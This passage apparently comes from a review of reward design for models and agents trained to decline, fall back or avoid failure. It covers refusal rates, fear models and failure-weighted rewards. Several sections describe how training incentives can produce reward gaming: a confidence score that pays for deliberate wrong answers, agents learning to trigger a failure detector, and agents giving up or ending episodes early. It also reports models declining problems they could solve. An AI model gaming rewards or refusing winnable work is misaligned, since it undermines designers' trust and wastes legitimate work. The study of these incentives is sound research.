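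A refusal can also depend on luck. When Mohamadi and colleagues let the model trained at L = 1 retry after each refusal, up to 64 attempts in all, its success rate rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and its refusal rate fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. Of the 19 percentage points of refusals that disappeared, 15 became correct answers, so the model could solve most of the puzzles it had first refused.

On competition mathematics, the refusals were better limited to problems the model could not solve. A 4-billion-parameter model was trained on the two hardest levels of the MATH benchmark, and the table shows results on 2,538 problems. The last column shows how often the model trained without a penalty solved the problems that each penalised model usually declined.

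| Penalty L | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Unpenalised model's success on the declined problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | – |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 41.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 54.8% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 75.2% |

In every row the last figure is below the threshold for that penalty, so answering the whole declined set would have lost points. At L = 10, however, three quarters of those answers would have been correct, and a designer who sets a high penalty accepts losing such correct answers.

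### A race between learning to solve and learning to decline

The threshold stays fixed while the model's skill changes during training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) applies the same scoring rule to school-level word problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was right about 70% of the time when it answered. At that accuracy, answering everything breaks even at a penalty of about 2.3, the critical value. In a run with a penalty 1.25 times the critical value, answering was worthwhile only above 75% accuracy. The model passed that level within 40 training steps and so kept answering most problems. It declined 11% of those it had found difficult before training and 1% of the rest. In a run at four times the critical value, it declined even problems it had always solved.

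Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found that an agent can learn to give up almost at once. They give a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and c for a safe fallback, so the best policy is to try whenever the chance of success is above c. In one test, a small network steered through mazes where it could always reach the goal, but a safe square was much easier to reach. With c = 0.4, networks trained with two standard group-relative methods were going to the safe square every time within a few updates. With c = 0.1, the network stopped using the safe square. It kept some success only when c was around 0.2, and even then it soon stopped improving.

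Their remedy changes what training maximises to

(1 − c) log(chance of success) + c log(1 − chance of error).

A logarithm falls more steeply as its argument nears zero, so the pressure to succeed grows as success becomes rarer. The successes in a group share one fixed amount of credit, and all the attempts that avoid an error share another. Suppose a group of 16 attempts has one success, five fallbacks and ten errors, and c is 0.4. If the algorithm only subtracts the group's average reward, the success has an advantage of 0.81 and each fallback 0.21, so the five fallbacks together get more reinforcement than the success. Under the new rule, the success has an advantage of about 0.60 and each fallback about 0.004. If all 16 attempts fall back, though, they receive equal credit and the model still learns nothing from the group.

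With this method, a 4-billion-parameter model told to be careful cut its errors on AIME problems from 79.1% to 8.9%. Its success rate, which had been at most 21%, fell by 3.1 percentage points, so it lost at least one in seven of its successes. In the game Minesweeper, where revealing a mine ends the attempt, a fallback reward of 0.5 raised success from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut errors from 17.0% to 6.0%. Without that reward, errors became much more frequent late in the game, when the model had little to lose by gambling. Ordinary training with the same fallback reward produced a model that never won and never hit a mine. Arora and colleagues did not test coding agents or long tasks, where giving up early would waste the most work.

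The repair by Che and colleagues separates the forecast from the decision to stop by making the model answer every question and report its confidence. They also warn that a common score for the reported confidence can reward deliberate errors on hard questions. The score is 1 − (Y − c)², where c is the reported confidence and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that reports its true chance p of being right averages 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.76 at p = 0.4. If it instead answers wrongly on purpose and reports zero confidence, it scores 1. Adding a reward for correct answers with a weight above 1 removes this incentive. With a weight of 2, the model averages 1.56 when it tries to answer correctly at p = 0.4, and still gets 1 when it errs on purpose.

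Confidence reports can also be too coarse for a high threshold. On the MATH problems, Mohamadi and colleagues compared models trained to decline with one that reported its confidence and answered only above the threshold. At L = 1 the two approaches did about equally well. At L = 10 the confidence method answered 42.7% of problems correctly and 2.6% wrongly, while the model trained to decline answered 62.9% correctly and 2.8% wrongly.

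Some questions are lost causes for every model because they leave out information needed to answer them. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewards a model for declining such questions and for identifying what is missing. Its 3-billion-parameter model handled unanswerable questions about as well as much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1, and still did well on answerable ones. Requiring the model to name the missing information makes a refusal checkable, because a model that gives up on a hard but answerable question has nothing missing to name.

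### What a detector's mistakes do

A trainer who wants to change the penalties once an attempt has failed needs a way to detect the failure. Suppose that 30 of 100 attempts would succeed, and that a detector flags all 70 doomed attempts and 3 of the winnable ones. Its flags are then right 96% of the time (70 of 73), even though it wrongly flags 10% of the winnable attempts.

In the running example, the prize is 10 and the step penalty is 0.2. Suppose the detector raises its flags at step 5 and every successful attempt takes all 20 steps. If a flag switches off the penalties for the remaining steps, a success returns 10 − 4 = 6 without a flag and 10 − 1 = 9 with one. Training then reinforces whatever made the three winnable attempts look hopeless, so an agent that can learn to trigger the detector and still win will do so.

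Now suppose that penalties start when the detector flags an attempt. An agent that knows only that its attempt was flagged has a 3/73 chance of success, worth about 0.41 points, and faces penalties totaling 3 points over the 15 remaining steps. It quits if it can, though it would have continued without the penalties, and the designer loses 3 of the 30 successes.

| Detector's mistake | A flag switches penalties off | A flag switches penalties on |
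|---|---|---|
| Flags a winnable attempt | The agent gains by looking doomed | The agent may give up a recovery |
| Misses a doomed attempt | The penalties continue, so quitting or not starting stays attractive | The failure goes unpunished, so the deterrent is weaker |

The same detector also becomes less reliable as the agent improves. If 90 of 100 attempts would succeed, it flags the 10 that would fail and 9 that would succeed, so nearly half of its flags are wrong. A designer who checked it early in training could miss this. Deducting step penalties only from attempts that end in success avoids the problem, because it needs no detector.

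### Penalising states that seem to lead to disaster

A detector can also predict a failure and add a penalty before it happens. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first released in 2016) presents a method of this kind for agents that keep repeating fatal mistakes. Once such an agent has learned to avoid a disaster, it stops collecting examples of it. The network that estimates future reward then gradually forgets the danger, and the agent starts making the same mistake again.

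The remedy is a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within k steps. Whenever a catastrophe occurs, the software stores the last k states before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. It never deletes the dangerous examples. At each step, the software subtracts λF from the usual learning target, where F is the fear model's output for the next state and λ is a constant.

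The fear model trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, so when danger is rare, its output overstates the true probability of danger and causes some false alarms. If 1% of all states are dangerous, a state with an average risk of 1% gets an output of about 50%.

Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward an agent can lose because of the fear penalty. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that an optimal policy is in a danger state. With an accurate fear model, the policy that is best under the penalty loses at most λε of average reward per step. This is because the original optimal policy loses at most λε to the penalty, and the new best policy must score at least as well with the penalty included. Its reward without the penalty can't be lower than that score, because the penalty only subtracts. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most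 0.005 per step. With λ = 40, which they used on one toy problem, the loss could be 0.4, which is too large for the guarantee to be of much use. A second theorem covers an imperfect fear model and shows that the extra loss shrinks as the number of training examples grows. Its proof contains a constant of 3,200, so the theorem is more useful for showing that more data helps than for estimating the loss in a real system.

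Experiments with the method on three Atari games treated every lost life as a catastrophe. Agents trained with the fear penalty earned more reward in all three. In Asteroids they also died less often. In Seaquest they died about as often as ordinary agents, because they later accepted more deaths in exchange for more points. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, an agent that explored at random never scored within the time allowed, while the agent with fear learned quickly. The penalty evidently guided that agent as well as deterring it.

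The choice of k determined whether the penalty came in time. In a pole-balancing task, some fear models with a small k gave a high output only in the last five moves before a fall, when the agent could no longer prevent it. Those runs did badly because the penalty, like one applied after failure, came too late to teach the agent anything. Models that also gave moderate outputs in mildly dangerous states did much better, and Lipton and colleagues used k = 20 for this task.

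These penalties could also lead the agent to prefer ending the episode quickly, although this is an inference from the algorithm and Lipton and colleagues report no such behaviour. The agent loses λF on every step it spends in danger, but loses λ only once when the episode ends. Suppose an escape takes ten steps with F = 0.5. The fear penalty for escaping is 5λ and the penalty for dying at once is λ, so dying scores better if the rewards during and after the escape total less than 4λ. With λ = 0.5 that threshold is only 2 points, and a competent player would normally expect more, but with λ = 40 it is 160 points. The risk is therefore greatest for an agent with a large λ, a slow escape and little expected reward.

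As written, the algorithm subtracts λ at every terminal state, including success. This did no harm in games where every ending was a death, but in a task with a goal, it would penalise the agent for reaching that goal.

### Learning from failed attempts where the failure happened

Sometimes an agent gets no signal that it has failed. If a robot pushes an object off a table, it can no longer complete its task, but the episode continues and the reward stays at zero. According to *Learning Better Rewards by Understanding Failure Over Time*, failure then "looks indistinguishable from unproductive exploration" to the agent. In *TW-CRL*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) call this a trap state, meaning a state from which every action leads only to other trap states.

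Their method learns a reward for each state from complete attempts, both successful and failed. It labels the state at step t with +w(t) if the attempt succeeded and −w(t) if it failed, where

w(t) = 1 − (1 − f(t))^t and f(t) = (e^(αt) − 1)/(e^(αT) − 1).

T is the length of the attempt and α is a constant. The weight rises from 0 to 1, on the assumption that an agent is more likely to be in a trap late in a failed attempt than early. With T = 20 and α = 0.2, the weight is 0.15 at step 5, 0.72 at step 10 and almost 1 at step 15. A network learns to predict these labels. The agent then trains on the predicted rewards, and its new attempts are added to the data.

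Li and colleagues compared the method with six others on eight simulated tasks, five times each. The table shows average returns, where higher is better.

| Task | TW-CRL | Best of the six others |
|---|---|---|
| U-shaped maze | 273.1 | 208.2 |
| First maze with traps | 253.1 | 196.3 |
| Second maze with traps | 201.3 | 113.9 |
| Robot arm pushing an object | −34.9 | −76.1 |
| Robot arm reaching a point | −6.0 | −6.0 |
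| Humanoid standing up | 144.7 | 135.4 |
| Four-legged walker | 24.3 | 18.7 |
| Car climbing out of a valley | 94.2 | 94.0 |

The largest gains came in the mazes and the pushing task, where irreversible mistakes are possible. In the mazes with traps, replacing the weights with a constant +1 or −1 slowed learning and lowered the final return, most clearly in the second maze. Using only successes or only failures also did worse than using both. In the first of these mazes, the agent could use a shortcut absent from all 35 demonstrations, because the early parts of an attempt have so little weight.

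However, the weights put the largest penalties near the end of the episode rather than at the mistake. If the plan in the running example fails for good at step 5, the decisive state gets a label of −0.15 and the idle states near the end get about −1. The learning algorithm still has to trace the penalty back to the decision that caused it. In effect, the method learns post-failure penalties. This is safe in the setting that Li and colleagues define, where an episode has a fixed number of steps and the agent can't shorten it. In a task where falling over ends the episode, the same learned reward could teach the agent to fall as soon as it entered a trap, though they did not test this.

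The method can also penalise a hard state as if it were a trap. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a failed attempt need not end in a real trap, and treat its last state as a stand-in for one. Suppose a state occurs late in four attempts, and three of them fail. The network's best prediction is the average of the labels, about −0.5, although the agent can succeed from there a quarter of the time. A late state gets a positive reward only if more than half of the attempts that pass through it succeed. Most attempts fail early in training, so the method may penalise much of the route to the goal. The successful demonstrations at the start partly offset this.

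### Failures that a program can check

A program can verify that a robot has fallen, an agent has broken a rule or a test has failed, so it can penalise these events as they happen without guessing. This is why Li and Shi restrict penalties to actions that a program can recognise as wrong. But none of these events proves that the task is lost. A robot can get up, and a programmer normally fails several tests before passing them. A program can only predict whether success is still possible, unless the task is simple enough for it to search every continuation.

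In a simulator, the trainer can replace part of the forecast with a measurement by saving a doubtful state and continuing from it many times. If ten independent continuations all fail, the current policy's chance of success from that state is below 26%, with 95% confidence. If 50 fail, it is below 6%. In the running example, staying at step 5 scores better than leaving only if the chance of success is above 30%, so ten failures are enough to justify leaving. The measurement applies only to the current policy, and a better policy might still succeed.

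Che and colleagues also used repeated trials, but on the 500 questions that their model had mostly learned to refuse. At several points in training, they made it answer each question 256 times. In each of three runs, between 432 and 461 of the questions stayed above the 82% threshold throughout, even after allowing for chance. Without that check, they could not have told from the training log whether the model had learned its limits or stopped trying.

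A wrong forecast does the most harm to hard but winnable attempts, because these look most like failures and an improving agent can learn the most from them. A trainer with only a forecast can use it to choose which states to practise from, or as a stopping threshold after training. A mistake then wastes some effort or loses a single attempt, whereas the same mistake in the reward teaches the agent to give up in every similar case.
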